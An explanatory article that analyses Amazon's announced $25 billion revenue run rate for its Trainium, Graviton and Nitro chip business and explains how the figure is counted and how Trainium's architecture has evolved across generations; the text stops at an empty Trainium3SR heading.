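# Amazon's chip business and its $25 billion revenue run rate

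## What did Amazon announce, and what are the chips?

Amazon designs some of the chips in its data centers, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out the machines that contain them. Amazon calls this its chips business and counts three product families in it. Trainium is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the large matrix calculations used in AI. Graviton is a general-purpose processor, or CPU. Nitro is a line of cards and chips that handle networking, storage and security inside AWS's servers.

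On 30 July 2026, Amazon said its chip business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $25 billion. A run rate is the revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Unlike Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, Amazon does not yet sell its chips outright, so nearly all of this revenue comes from renting them out.

### The wording of 30 July

In its results release for the three months to 30 June, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had "exceeded a $25 billion annual revenue run rate for its chips business". It also wrote that the business was growing at triple-digit percentages year over year, so the run rate had at least doubled in twelve months.

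Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, repeated the claim almost word for word on the earnings call that day. When an analyst later asked about selling Trainium to other companies' data centers, Jassy shortened the claim to "over $25 billion in annual revenue at this point", according to the transcript in VectorShift's *The call in brief* (2026). Taken literally, that overstates the revenue, because a business that doubles in a year has taken in a good deal less over the past twelve months than its current run rate.

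In the quarter around the announcement, sales at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reached $42.2 billion, up 37% from $30.9 billion a year before. Fortune (2026) reported this as the division's fastest growth in 18 quarters. AWS's annualized sales were $169 billion, so the $25 billion chip run rate equals about 15% of the division's revenue. AWS earned $16.6 billion of Amazon's $27.5 billion in operating income, and its backlog, the future revenue that customers have already agreed to, stood at $496 billion. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026) reported that Jassy raised planned capital spending for 2026 to $220 billion, citing the price of memory and other components, and said that even this would not buy enough capacity to meet the year's demand. For the three months to 30 September, Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion, up 39%.

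In the July release, one line above the chip figure, Amazon also reported that "AWS's AI business" had passed a $25 billion run rate and, like the chip business, was growing at triple-digit percentages. Jassy put both figures in one clause in his statement at the top of the release, but they were in separate sentences on the call and in the published remarks.

The AI and chips businesses happened to pass a $25 billion revenue run rate in the same quarter. In the shareholder letter that Amazon (2026) published in April, Jassy had put the AI business at over $15 billion and the chips business at over $20 billion.

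The AI figure classifies revenue by what the customer is doing, and the chips figure by whose chips the customer is using. When a start-up rents Nvidia processors from AWS to train a model, its spending adds to the AI figure but adds little or nothing to the chips figure. A bank that keeps its customer database on Graviton machines adds to the chips figure and little or nothing to the AI figure. A laboratory that trains a model on Trainium presumably adds to both, so summing the two figures would count some revenue twice. Amazon did not define the AI business in the release, so the exact boundary between the two has to be inferred.

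Press coverage often lost the distinction. CRN gave each figure its own paragraph, and Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, correctly called it a "custom silicon business". But Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Has a $25B Chip Business* said that this part of Amazon sells "custom AI chips". The business does not sell the chips, and only one of its three chip families is for AI. When Amazon announced the earlier $20 billion mark in its first-quarter results, it said the business was "inclusive of Graviton, Trainium, and Nitro".

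Graviton adds substantially to the total. *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, the company's own account by Schultz, reports that more than 130,000 customers use servers built on Graviton and that over half of the new processing power AWS adds runs on it. Amazon also says that 98% of the 1,000 largest customers of EC2, its service for renting computers, use Graviton. That figure covers every generation of the chip (CRN applied it only to the newest, Graviton5), and it counts any customer that uses some Graviton, even one that also relies heavily on Intel or AMD processors. Amazon's July release did not divide the $25 billion among the chip families, so the share from AI accelerators has to be estimated.

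The looser label doesn't match how Amazon classifies its own business, though there is a case for it because a growing part of Graviton's work comes from AI customers. Jassy divides AWS into AI and "core", meaning everything else, and on the July call he described the CPU work that AI customers bring as growth in core.

### What each chip does in a data center

A data center is a building full of servers, which are computers that other computers reach over a network. Every server has a CPU, and a modern server CPU has dozens of cores or more. Each core follows instructions one after another, and the CPU can switch quickly between very different jobs, such as looking up a record, checking a password or compiling a program. Websites, databases and business software run on CPUs. Amazon's Graviton is a CPU based on designs from the British company Arm. It competes with Intel and AMD processors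 that use the x86 instruction set.

An accelerator gives up most of that flexibility. A language model consists of billions of numbers arranged in large grids, or matrices. Producing a single word of output means multiplying and adding nearly all the numbers the model uses for that step. Each operation is simple and most do not depend on one another, so a chip with many small multiplying units working in parallel finishes far sooner than a CPU. Nvidia's GPUs, which began as graphics chips, do this work in most of the world's AI data centers, and Trainium does the same kind of work.

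Amazon's Nitro networking cards handle work that takes up part of the CPU's time in an ordinary server. A server has to exchange data with storage and with other servers. In a cloud it also has to keep customers apart, because several of them may be renting slices of the same machine. Software called a hypervisor creates those slices, each of which behaves like a separate computer. This is called virtualization. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* describes Nitro as taking over both virtualization and input and output, which leaves the CPU more time to run customers' programs. Nitro is in every AWS server, including those that hold Nvidia's chips.

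A coding assistant that works as an agent, taking actions as well as answering questions, uses all of this hardware in a single job. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a bug. The request passes through the network hardware to a server full of accelerators, where the model works out what to try and writes a few lines of code. Another server runs the code on its CPUs and sends back the result. The model reads the result on the accelerators and tries again, and the cycle may repeat dozens of times. Jassy's argument that the AI boom also increases demand for Graviton depends on loops like this one. He made a version of the argument on the April earnings call, naming code generation, multi-step tasks and reinforcement learning as sources of "massive CPU demand" (Amazon, 2026). (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, often run on CPUs, and a scoring program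 rewards its successes.) The mechanism is sound, though Jassy has an interest in stressing it because Amazon rents out both kinds of chip.

Accelerators are used for two jobs, training and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers. The model processes enormous amounts of data, and after each batch the system adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the output. Schultz notes that training the largest models can occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so the connections between them are nearly as important as the chips themselves. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. A single answer needs far less computing than training, but the demand continues for as long as people use the model, and users notice delay.

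Trainium was once only for training, as its name suggests, and Amazon had a separate chip, Inferentia, for inference. Trainium now does both. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies use ready-made models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, runs most of its inference on Trainium.

### Renting a chip and making one

A company that wants computing power can buy the hardware or rent it. A buyer of Nvidia's chips pays for them once and owns them, but must also find a building, electricity, cooling, network equipment and staff. A customer of AWS's EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud) service rents an "instance", which is a computer or a slice of one, and AWS supplies everything else. Some customers pay only for the time they use, while others sign long contracts. Jassy said on the July call that customers were taking most of AWS's AI capacity on terms of at least five years. Bedrock customers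 pay for a model's answers instead of renting an instance, and need not know which chip produced them.

SiliconANGLE (2026) described the earlier $20 billion figure as the run rate of instances powered by Amazon's chips. Customers who pay for an instance are paying to use the whole machine, along with the building and power behind it, so Amazon's $25 billion is not directly comparable to Nvidia's chip revenue. Jassy said on the call that there was "a real chance" of Amazon supplying Trainium chips to customers separately from its cloud, which would make the two companies' chip revenue more comparable.

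Amazon's design unit, Annapurna Labs, designs the chips and their software, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them in Taiwan. Erlichman (2026), in *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia*, toured the unit's offices in Austin, Texas, and found no clean rooms, but saw test benches where engineers vary the voltage and temperature to see whether finished parts still work. Ron Diamant, a lead architect at the unit, told Amazon that his team designs the complete system first and then the chip that would suit it best. A company that sells chips to many customers has less freedom to do this because its products must fit into all their systems. By designing its own accelerators, Amazon can avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin on them, but TSMC also makes Nvidia's chips, so the two companies still compete for its production capacity.

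### Annapurna Labs

Amazon wanted its own chips because it runs so many computers that hardware fitted to its workloads could lower both its costs and its customers' bills. Later, it and the other large cloud companies also wanted to rely less on Nvidia for AI (Fortune, 2025).

Amazon's chip work began with a supplier, Annapurna Labs, a small Israeli firm that kept its plans secret and focused on low-power chips for networking and servers. Amazon started working with it around 2013, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, and the two companies developed Nitro hardware together before Amazon bought the firm in 2015. Press reports put the price at about $350 million, and some estimates run to $400 million. The deal attracted little notice. It came more than seven years before ChatGPT, when Annapurna's engineers were trying to make an ordinary cloud cheaper to run.

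Graviton followed in 2018. Jassy wrote in the April letter that virtually all CPU work had run on Intel's chips until then. The AI chips came next, with Inferentia in 2019 and the first Trainium in 2020. Amazon unveiled Trainium2 in 2023 and began shipping Trainium3 at the start of 2026. The chips business therefore had two established product lines before it had an AI training chip, and the $25 billion includes revenue from those earlier lines.

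AWS is still developing all three lines. On 1 December 2026, its chief executive, Matt Garman, presented Nitro V7 and Trainium4 in his keynote at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. AWS also introduced Trainium3SR, a version of the current chip for faster inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances across infra*). Garman said in the keynote that AWS already had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and planned to install two million more over the next two years (excerpted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

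## What does a $25 billion run rate measure?

A run rate of $25 billion a year works out at $6.25 billion a quarter, assuming Amazon multiplied the quarter's chip revenue by four, as it does for AWS as a whole. The AWS run rates it gave in July and October, $169 billion and $184 billion, are each four times the quarter's sales.

Amazon has not published how it calculates the run rate for its chips business. It could have multiplied June's revenue by twelve instead of the quarter's revenue by four. The monthly method gives a higher figure for any growing business because June is the last month of the quarter, but the difference would be small. A business that doubles in a year grows by about 6% a month, so June's revenue would be about 6% above the quarter's monthly average. A run rate of $25 billion on the monthly method would then be about $23.6 billion on the quarterly one. The choice of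 which products to count matters more, and Amazon has changed that more than once.

### Four disclosures in nine months

In October 2025, Amazon described the revenue of a single chip, Trainium2, without giving a dollar figure. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Amazon (2026) gave one combined figure for Trainium and Graviton. It added Nitro to the count in April.

| Results release | Quarter it reports | Products named | Amazon's wording |
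|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | July to September 2025 | Trainium2 | "a multi-billion-dollar business that grew 150% quarter over quarter" |
| February 2026 | October to December 2025 | Trainium, Graviton | "combined annual revenue run rate of over $10 billion" |
| April 2026 | January to March 2026 | Graviton, Trainium, Nitro | "Exceeded $20 billion annual revenue run rate" |
| July 2026 | April to June 2026 | None | "Exceeded a $25 billion annual revenue run rate" |

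Amazon's chip business grew nearly 40% in the first quarter, according to Jassy in the excerpt from the April earnings call that Amazon published. Plotting the run rates of $10 billion, $20 billion and $25 billion overstates that growth, because the first two figures make the business appear to have doubled in one quarter. Dividing $20 billion by 1.4 gives a run rate of about $14 billion for the end of 2025, compared with the "over $10 billion" Amazon gave in February. Nitro, which Amazon had not counted before, presumably explains some of the $4 billion difference. The rest may be because the February figure was well above $10 billion, since "over $10 billion" could also describe $13 billion. Amazon has never disclosed Nitro's revenue, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference each explains.

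The April and July figures make a fairer comparison. Amazon's July release named no products, but 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), a Chinese-language report on re:Invent, describes the $25 billion as covering all three product lines. The run rate grew from $20 billion to $25 billion, or 25% in a quarter. Both figures are minimums, and if each true figure was within a billion dollars of its minimum, growth was between 19% and 30%. That is slower than the first quarter's pace, but 25% a quarter still compounds to about 144% a year, which fits Amazon's "triple-digit" description.

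Based on these figures, the chips business took in roughly $18 billion at most over the twelve months to June. Amazon gave no total for the third quarter of 2025, but it was presumably no higher than the fourth quarter's, which was about $3.6 billion. Revenue was then $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.25 billion in the second. The twelve-month total is well short of the "over $25 billion in annual revenue" that Jassy mentioned to an analyst in July.

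The series also gives a rough idea of how much the chips contribute to AWS's growth. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, AWS's quarterly sales rose by $2.0 billion and chip revenue rose by about $1.4 billion, equal to 70% of that increase. In the second quarter, AWS's sales rose by $4.6 billion and chip revenue by about $1.25 billion, equal to 27% of the increase. But some of the chip revenue replaces revenue AWS already had. When a customer moves a database from an Intel machine to a Graviton one, Amazon's chip revenue rises by the full rent of the new machine, while AWS's total sales stay about the same, or fall a little if the new machine is cheaper.

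Amazon appears not to have raised the figure since July. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of the October earnings call, reported customers' savings from the chips but no new run rate. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026), published two days after the call, gave $25 billion as the current pace. According to 金融界, Amazon was still citing the second-quarter number in December, adding only that year-over-year growth had stayed in triple digits in the third quarter. Ron Diamant, the Annapurna architect, expected revenue to be significantly higher a year later.

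Another quarter of 25% growth would have taken the run rate past $31 billion. At 9%, the rate at which AWS as a whole grew from the second quarter to the third, it would have reached only about $27 billion. Companies like to announce when they pass round numbers such as $30 billion, so the lack of a new figure may mean that growth slowed over the summer. But this is weak evidence, because Amazon chooses when to give the number, and in October it had AWS's fastest growth in nearly five years to put in the headline.

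### The $50 billion estimate

In Amazon's April shareholder letter, Jassy wrote that the run rate, then $20 billion, was "somewhat understated" because Amazon earned money from its chips only through EC2. He estimated that if the chips business were a separate company and sold the chips produced this year to AWS and others, its annual run rate would be about $50 billion. He repeated the estimate on the earnings call, just before ranking Amazon among the top three data center chip businesses.

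Amazon has not published the calculation, but its logic can be inferred. A company that sells a chip records the whole price at once, while a company that rents it out records the income over several years. The gap between the two figures depends mostly on how fast the company is growing.

In an example with invented prices, a chip sells for $10,000 or rents for $4,000 a year over four years, for a total of $16,000. Each year's chips go into service halfway through the year on average, so a rented chip earns $2,000 in its first calendar year, $4,000 in each of the next three and $2,000 in its fifth.

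Suppose output doubles every year. For each chip made this year, the company made half a chip last year, a quarter of a chip the year before, and so on. This year's chip earns $2,000 in rent. Last year's half chip also earns $2,000, because it works for the full year, and the older ones earn $1,000, $500 and $125. The total, $5,625, is 56% of the $10,000 the company would have received from selling this year's chip.

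Now suppose output is flat at one chip a year. The company collects $2,000 from one chip, $4,000 from each of three others and $2,000 from a fifth. The total is $16,000, or 160% of the revenue from selling.

| Output each year | Rent collected this year, per chip made this year | Rent as a share of the $10,000 sale price |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | $16,000 | 160% |
| Grows 30% | about $10,000 | about 100% |
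| Doubles | $5,625 | 56% |
| Triples | about $3,950 | about 40% |

The price and the rent are the same in every row, so Jassy's claim that selling would bring in much more than renting largely reflects how quickly the business is growing. If growth slowed, the gap would close, and below about 30% a year the renter would report more revenue than the seller. Renting brings in the money later, but in the example it brings in more in total, although Amazon also has to house and power the chip. EconoTimes reported in October that direct sales may bring in revenue earlier, while renting can bring in more over five or six years.

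Amazon's ratio in April was $20 billion to $50 billion, or 40%. At the invented prices, that would require output to triple every year. But Jassy seems to have compared two different periods. The $20 billion was the first quarter's annualized pace, whereas "chips produced this year" presumably means all of 2026. When a business doubles over a year, its first-quarter run rate is about three-quarters of its full-year revenue. Three-quarters of 56% is a little over 40%, so a business that only doubles each year would come close to Amazon's ratio.

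Extending the rental period changes the share little while growth is this fast. Jassy puts the useful life of chips and servers at five to six years. With six years of rent at $4,000, the share rises from 160% to 240% if output is flat. If output doubles, it rises only from 56% to 59%, because there are few of the oldest chips.

The sale price matters much more, but Amazon has not disclosed what price it assumed, so the estimate is hard to check. If the invented chip sold for $15,000, every percentage in the table would fall by a third. Since AWS would be by far the largest customer, most of the $50 billion would be paid by one part of Amazon to another, at a price no outside buyer had tested. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) argues that the established chip sellers charge such large markups that Amazon could profitably undercut them. For the same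 number of chips, an estimate at those sellers' prices could be much higher than one at Amazon's own lower prices.

The $50 billion estimate also corresponds to April's $20 billion run rate. Dividing July's $25 billion by it gives 50%, but that compares a newer run rate with an older estimate.

### What the rent pays for

Timing makes rental revenue smaller than sales revenue in a growing business, but rent also covers more than the chip, which makes rental revenue larger. In the example, the customer pays $16,000 to use a $10,000 chip. The extra $6,000 has to cover the rest of the machine, its building and power, staff, software and financing, and whatever is left is profit. Financing is a cost because, as Jassy wrote, AWS pays for land, power, buildings and equipment between 6 and 24 months before it starts billing customers.

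Amazon has not explained how it decides which revenue belongs to the chips. For Trainium and Graviton, it could simply count the full rent of any machine built around one of them. SiliconANGLE described the April figure as the run rate of instances powered by Amazon's chips, which suggests something like this.

The rule does not work for Nitro, which is in every AWS server and which no customer rents by itself. If Amazon counted the full rent of every machine with Nitro inside, the chips figure would include almost all of EC2's revenue. The figure equals 15% of AWS's sales, which looks much too small for that. Amazon presumably credits Nitro with part of each machine's rent or with an internal price per card, but outsiders can only guess the amount.

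It is also unclear how much Bedrock revenue the run rate includes. Amazon usually charges Bedrock customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and the price covers both the model and the computing. If a company spends a dollar on answers from Anthropic's Claude running on a Trainium chip, Amazon could count the whole dollar as chip revenue, or only the part that pays for computing. It could also count none of it, if by "EC2" Jassy meant only customers who rent machines directly.

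How the chips figure counts Bedrock revenue matters more each quarter. Amazon reported that customers' spending on Bedrock grew by 170% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, and in July it said that customers had spent more in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined. If the chips figure includes the full price customers pay for Bedrock, some of its growth comes from selling access to other companies' models.

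### The overlap with the AI figure

The revenue overlap between the chips figure and the separate $25 billion run rate for AWS's AI business is unlikely to be small. 金融界 reports that Claude alone runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips.

The two run rates add up to $50 billion, which is also Jassy's estimate for a standalone chip company. The match is a coincidence, because his estimate concerns chip sales that have not taken place.

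The combined run rate of the two businesses is $50 billion minus the overlap. If Trainium accounted for a hypothetical $15 billion of the chips figure, and all of that was AI work, the combined run rate would be $35 billion. That is 21% of AWS's sales, compared with 30% if the two figures are simply added.

The two figures have also grown at different speeds. Between the first and second quarters, the AI run rate rose by about $10 billion, from over $15 billion to over $25 billion, while the chips run rate rose by about $5 billion. Even if all of the new chip revenue came from AI work on Trainium, about half of the increase in AI revenue must have come from elsewhere. The most likely source is rented Nvidia GPUs. Payments for models and software may also have contributed, if Amazon does not credit them to the chips. All four run rates are minimums, so that share is approximate, but the AI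 figure is still a poor guide to Trainium's sales.

### What Amazon leaves out

Without a split of the $25 billion by product, it's hard to tell from the total's growth rate how fast each chip family is growing. Suppose the run rate doubled from $12.5 billion to $25 billion in a year. Graviton and Nitro together might have grown from $10 billion to $13 billion while Trainium grew almost fivefold, from $2.5 billion to $12 billion. Or all three might have doubled. Amazon's statement is consistent with both cases, but the first would mean rapid growth in AI chips alongside a mature processor business, while the second would be a broad expansion in which AI may play a smaller part.

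The October 2025 release comes closest to giving a separate figure for Trainium, but "multi-billion-dollar" could mean $2 billion or $8 billion, and it applied to only one generation of the chip. Growth of 150% in a quarter suggests that Trainium was then growing much faster than the business as a whole. For Graviton, Amazon tends to compare growth rates without giving revenue. In July, for example, it said that Graviton5 was growing nearly twice as fast as Graviton4 had.

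Another Amazon disclosure at least allows a check on the size of the total. According to 鲍, Amazon said in October that customers using Graviton and Trainium had saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter. Amazon claims that these chips offer roughly 30% to 40% better price-performance than the alternatives, meaning more computing work for each dollar. If so, a customer who spends a dollar on them avoids spending $1.30 to $1.40 elsewhere and saves 30 to 40 cents. Savings of $2 billion would then imply spending of $5 billion to $6.7 billion in the quarter, or $20 billion to $27 billion a year. The $25 billion run rate falls within that range. This is not independent confirmation, because Amazon may have calculated the savings from its own revenue figures.

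The run rate does not measure profit. Amazon reports results for three segments, North America, International and AWS, and includes the chip business in AWS. AWS's operating margin was 39% in the second quarter, but machines with Amazon's chips could have a higher or lower margin. The run rate also excludes the money Amazon saves by buying fewer Nvidia chips, because those savings are not revenue.

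Amazon probably does keep such accounts. In December 2025, it moved Annapurna Labs into a new organization under Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy rather than to AWS's chief executive. Xie and colleagues conclude from this that Annapurna now has its own profit-and-loss account outside AWS. To keep one, Amazon would need to set a price for the chips Annapurna supplies to AWS. Outsiders who knew that price could work out much of how Amazon arrived at the $50 billion.

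## How does Trainium work, and how has it changed?

Trainium mainly multiplies matrices. In a language model, one matrix holds weights, the numbers that training has set, and the other holds numbers that represent the text. For each number in the result, the chip takes a row of one matrix and a column of the other, multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the products. A single weight matrix in a large model can require tens of billions of multiplications for a prompt of a few hundred tokens. Multiplier circuits are easy to build on a chip, but getting numbers to them fast enough is harder, and many of the changes between generations of Trainium address that problem.

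### One multiplication, step by step

Trainium3, the current generation, has eight cores that share 144 gibibytes (GiB, about 155 billion bytes) of HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, which sits in four stacks beside the processor. Each core also has SRAM, a much smaller and faster kind of memory on the chip itself. According to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, a manual for programmers, a core has a 32 MiB "state buffer" for the matrices it is working on and a 2 MiB "partial sum buffer" for running totals. (A MiB is about a million bytes.)

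Suppose one core has to multiply an 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix by the numbers for 512 tokens. At one byte per weight, the matrix takes up 64 MiB, twice the state buffer's size. The software therefore cuts it into tiles, rectangular blocks that the hardware can process with one instruction each. For 8-bit numbers, a weight tile can measure 128 by 512.

Copying circuits bring tiles from HBM into the state buffer. The core then loads a weight tile into its tensor engine, a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers. Each multiplier holds four weights in place while the tokens' numbers stream through the grid. On every tick of a 2.4 GHz clock, each multiplier performs four multiplications and adds up the products. One core can perform 315 trillion operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately, and the whole chip can perform about 2,500 trillion.

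One pass covers only 512 of the 8,192 products that go into each result, so it produces a partial sum. The tensor engine writes this sum to the partial sum buffer, and each later pass adds to it until the total is complete after 16 passes. Other engines in the core then do the steps that are not matrix multiplications, such as rescaling the results, and return the output to the state buffer for the next layer.

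The job takes 1,024 passes of about 0.2 microseconds each, or roughly 220 microseconds at full speed. If the eight cores share the HBM's bandwidth equally, this core needs about 110 microseconds to fetch the weights. It can fetch the next tiles while it multiplies the current ones, so the tensor engine never waits. This works only because the core uses each weight 512 times, once for each token.

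### Tiles and threads

The copying circuits are direct memory access (DMA) engines, and a Trainium3 chip has 128 of them. They move data while the compute engines keep working. Each transfer needs a descriptor, a short record of the data's location, destination and layout. Trainium has descriptor generation engines that produce these records in hardware. This matters most for small transfers, because preparing the descriptor can take longer than copying the data. In *AWS Challenger*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) measured Trainium3 reaching its peak HBM speed with small transfers, which they found impossible on Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon's chip designers taught them the architecture and helped validate the experiments.

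A GPU instead runs many thousands of threads, small streams of instructions that each compute a little of the result. When one group of threads is waiting for data, the hardware switches to another, so the delay has little effect as long as there is other work to do. Trainium has a few large engines, and a single instruction covers an entire tile. The programmer or the compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, has to plan in advance where each tile will be and when. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*, the compiler manages the SRAM explicitly, whereas most processors have a cache that fills and empties automatically.

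Chen and colleagues argue that Trainium's design suits AI better because Nvidia started from a graphics chip and has had to keep adding to it. Nvidia's Volta generation added matrix units, Hopper added hardware for copying tiles, and Blackwell added a dedicated memory for running totals. Trainium has a counterpart to each, so the two designs have become more alike.

Planning everything in advance works better when a program's memory use is predictable than when it is irregular. Trainium3 handles irregular access a little better than earlier chips. It can gather three unevenly spaced columns of a tile with one instruction, where earlier chips needed three. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tile design once made Trainium's software a huge challenge, though they think Amazon has overcome it.

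### Why memory speed limits inference

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes the entire prompt, so the chip works on hundreds or thousands of tokens at once. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so for a single user the chip has only one token to work on.

With one token instead of 512, the core in the example still spends 110 microseconds fetching the weights, but the arithmetic takes less than half a microsecond at full speed, so the tensor engine is idle more than 99% of the time.

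A hypothetical model with 100 billion one-byte weights would fit in one Trainium3's memory. To generate each token for a single user, the chip has to read all 100 gigabytes, which takes about 20 milliseconds at 4.9 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes only 0.08 milliseconds, so the chip produces about 49 tokens a second. Doubling its memory bandwidth would nearly double that rate, but twice the arithmetic speed would barely change it.

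Cloud companies use much of the idle arithmetic capacity by serving many users together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone. In this example, with about 257 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. But the chip also has to stream each conversation's stored intermediate results, known as the KV cache, from HBM, as the AI company Zyphra points out. The model's weights leave about 55 gigabytes free, or 0.2 gigabytes for each of the 257 users, and long conversations can need far more. Sharing the chip also doesn't speed up any one user's answer.

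Faster memory therefore speeds up decode more than extra arithmetic does. Amazon gave Trainium3 about 70% more memory bandwidth than Trainium2 without adding memory stacks. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, attribute the gain to faster memory from SK Hynix and Micron, which carries 9.6 gigabits a second on each data pin. Trainium2's pins ran at 5.7, which they blame on Samsung's memory. AWS's manual lists Trainium3's bandwidth as 4.7 terabytes a second, but its specification page, *Trainium3 Architecture*, lists 4.9. The higher figure fits the reported pin speed, since an HBM3E stack has 1,024 data pins.

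Storing each weight in fewer bits also helps, because the chip has less to read. Trainium3 accepts 4-bit numbers, which halve the time decode spends reading weights compared with 8-bit ones. They help less in training and prefill, because the chip multiplies them no faster than 8-bit numbers. To limit the loss of accuracy, each group of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor, so a group of small numbers can use the full range of the format.

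### Joining chips into an UltraServer

Many models are too large for one chip. Amazon Ergo, an open-weight model released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, storing them would take the memory of at least eight Trainium3 chips. Dividing the model among more chips also speeds up decode, since each chip reads only its share of the weights.

In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes part of each result. The chips then have to exchange these parts and combine them before moving on. Zyphra counts two such exchanges per layer, so a model with 60 layers would need 120 per token. To generate 400 tokens a second, it would have about 21 microseconds for each exchange, even if the computing itself took no time.

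An ordinary data center network is too slow for the data these chips exchange, so Amazon connects a group of chips with its own fast links, called NeuronLink, and sells the group as an UltraServer. According to Patel and colleagues, NeuronLink gives each Trainium3 chip 1.2 terabytes a second in each direction. On the wider network that connects UltraServers, most Trainium3 chips get 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second, nearly 50 times less. Data can also move directly from one chip's SRAM to another's, whereas on Nvidia's GPUs, according to Patel and colleagues, a transfer has to start or end in HBM.

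Trainium2's UltraServer joins 64 chips in a torus, a four-by-four-by-four grid in which the two ends of each row are connected. Each chip links directly only to its neighbors, so a message between distant chips may have to cross six links. This arrangement is cheap and works well for "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token.

A torus suits a mixture-of-experts model less well. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Ergo has 256 experts and activates eight of them for each token, plus one shared expert that is always active, so each token uses only 55 billion of the model's weights (Xie and colleagues). If the experts are on different chips, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Patel and colleagues found that this traffic can overload a torus once the messages become large.

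Trainium3 UltraServers therefore connect their chips through switches. In an account of a September talk by Peter DeSantis, the executive who oversees the chip unit, Amazon (2026) wrote that it designs chips using data from real workloads rather than benchmarks. The move from a torus to switches is consistent with that. The air-cooled UltraServer has 64 chips and the liquid-cooled one has 144, each spread over two racks. The first switches had too few ports to connect every chip directly, so some messages in the larger version took four hops. Amazon planned to replace them with bigger switches later. Only 16 of each chip's 160 link lanes lead to the other rack, so engineers still have to consider where to place each part of a model.

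Patel and colleagues judged that the 64-chip version would be ample for mixture-of-experts models with two to three trillion weights, and that the larger version would offer a real benefit for models with more than four trillion. They expected most of 2026's Trainium3 chips to go into the smaller version because few data centers were ready for liquid cooling.

Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) claimed that the larger version has up to 4.4 times the computing performance of a Trainium2 UltraServer. The larger version has 2.25 times as many chips, and each chip is about 1.94 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Multiplying the two gives about 4.4, so more than half of the gain comes from having more chips.

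### Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4

Amazon made Trainium2 generally available at re:Invent in December 2024, according to TechPowerUp's *Amazon AWS Announces General Availability of Trainium2 Instances*, and did the same for Trainium3 a year later. The Trainium4 column in the table below contains only Amazon's targets. Amazon has given most of these as multiples of Trainium3's specifications, and the approximate values come from multiplying them out.

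| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (Amazon's targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General availability | December 2024 | December 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
| TSMC manufacturing process | N5 (5-nanometer class) | N3P (3-nanometer class) | Not given |
| 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 1,299 | 2,517 | Not given |
| 4-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | Not supported | 2,517 | About 25,000 (10 times) |
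| HBM capacity | 96 GiB | 144 GiB | About 288 GiB (2 times) |
| HBM bandwidth, terabytes a second | 2.9 | 4.9 | About 25 (5 times) |
| NeuronLink bandwidth, terabytes a second, both directions | 1.28 | 2.56 | About 5 (2 times) |
| Chips joined by fast links | 16 or 64 | 64 or 144 | Up to 1,152 |

Matt Garman gave the Trainium4 targets for arithmetic and memory in the keynote that Haranas excerpted. The figures for links and group size come from 智东西's conference report, *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). A year earlier, Amazon was aiming for six times the arithmetic and four times the memory bandwidth.

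The tenfold target is for 4-bit arithmetic, where Trainium3 is relatively weak. Many chips handle 4-bit numbers at twice their 8-bit speed. If Trainium4 does the same, that alone would account for a factor of two. Customers who keep their models in 8-bit form will probably see a smaller improvement. Decode will also gain less, because memory bandwidth rises only fivefold. Garman said that Trainium4 would also be twice as power-efficient. If that refers to 4-bit operations per watt, a chip running at full speed would draw about five times as much power as Trainium3.

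According to 智东西, AI agents helped Amazon raise the arithmetic target. Amazon had several agents run hundreds of experiments in parallel on the power consumption of a key training circuit. Formal methods, which check a design mathematically, eliminated versions that would compute wrong answers, and simulation software estimated the speed and power of the rest. The agents made the circuit 30% more energy-efficient in less than a week, where such work used to take months. That gain can't explain all of the two-thirds increase in the target, from six times to ten, and Trainium4 has dozens of other optimizations.

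Trainium4 also has a new way of compressing weights. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values. If those values are evenly spaced, several of them represent large weights that rarely occur, leaving fewer for the many weights near zero. In AWS's tests, even spacing achieved 78% of the format's possible precision, and placing more values near zero raised this to 84%. The new method, which encodes up to 256 weights together, reached 98%. Amazon says customers could use the improvement to reduce each weight to 3 bits with similar quality. For the invented model with 100 billion weights, this would reduce the data read for each token from 50 gigabytes to 37.5.

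### Trainium3SR

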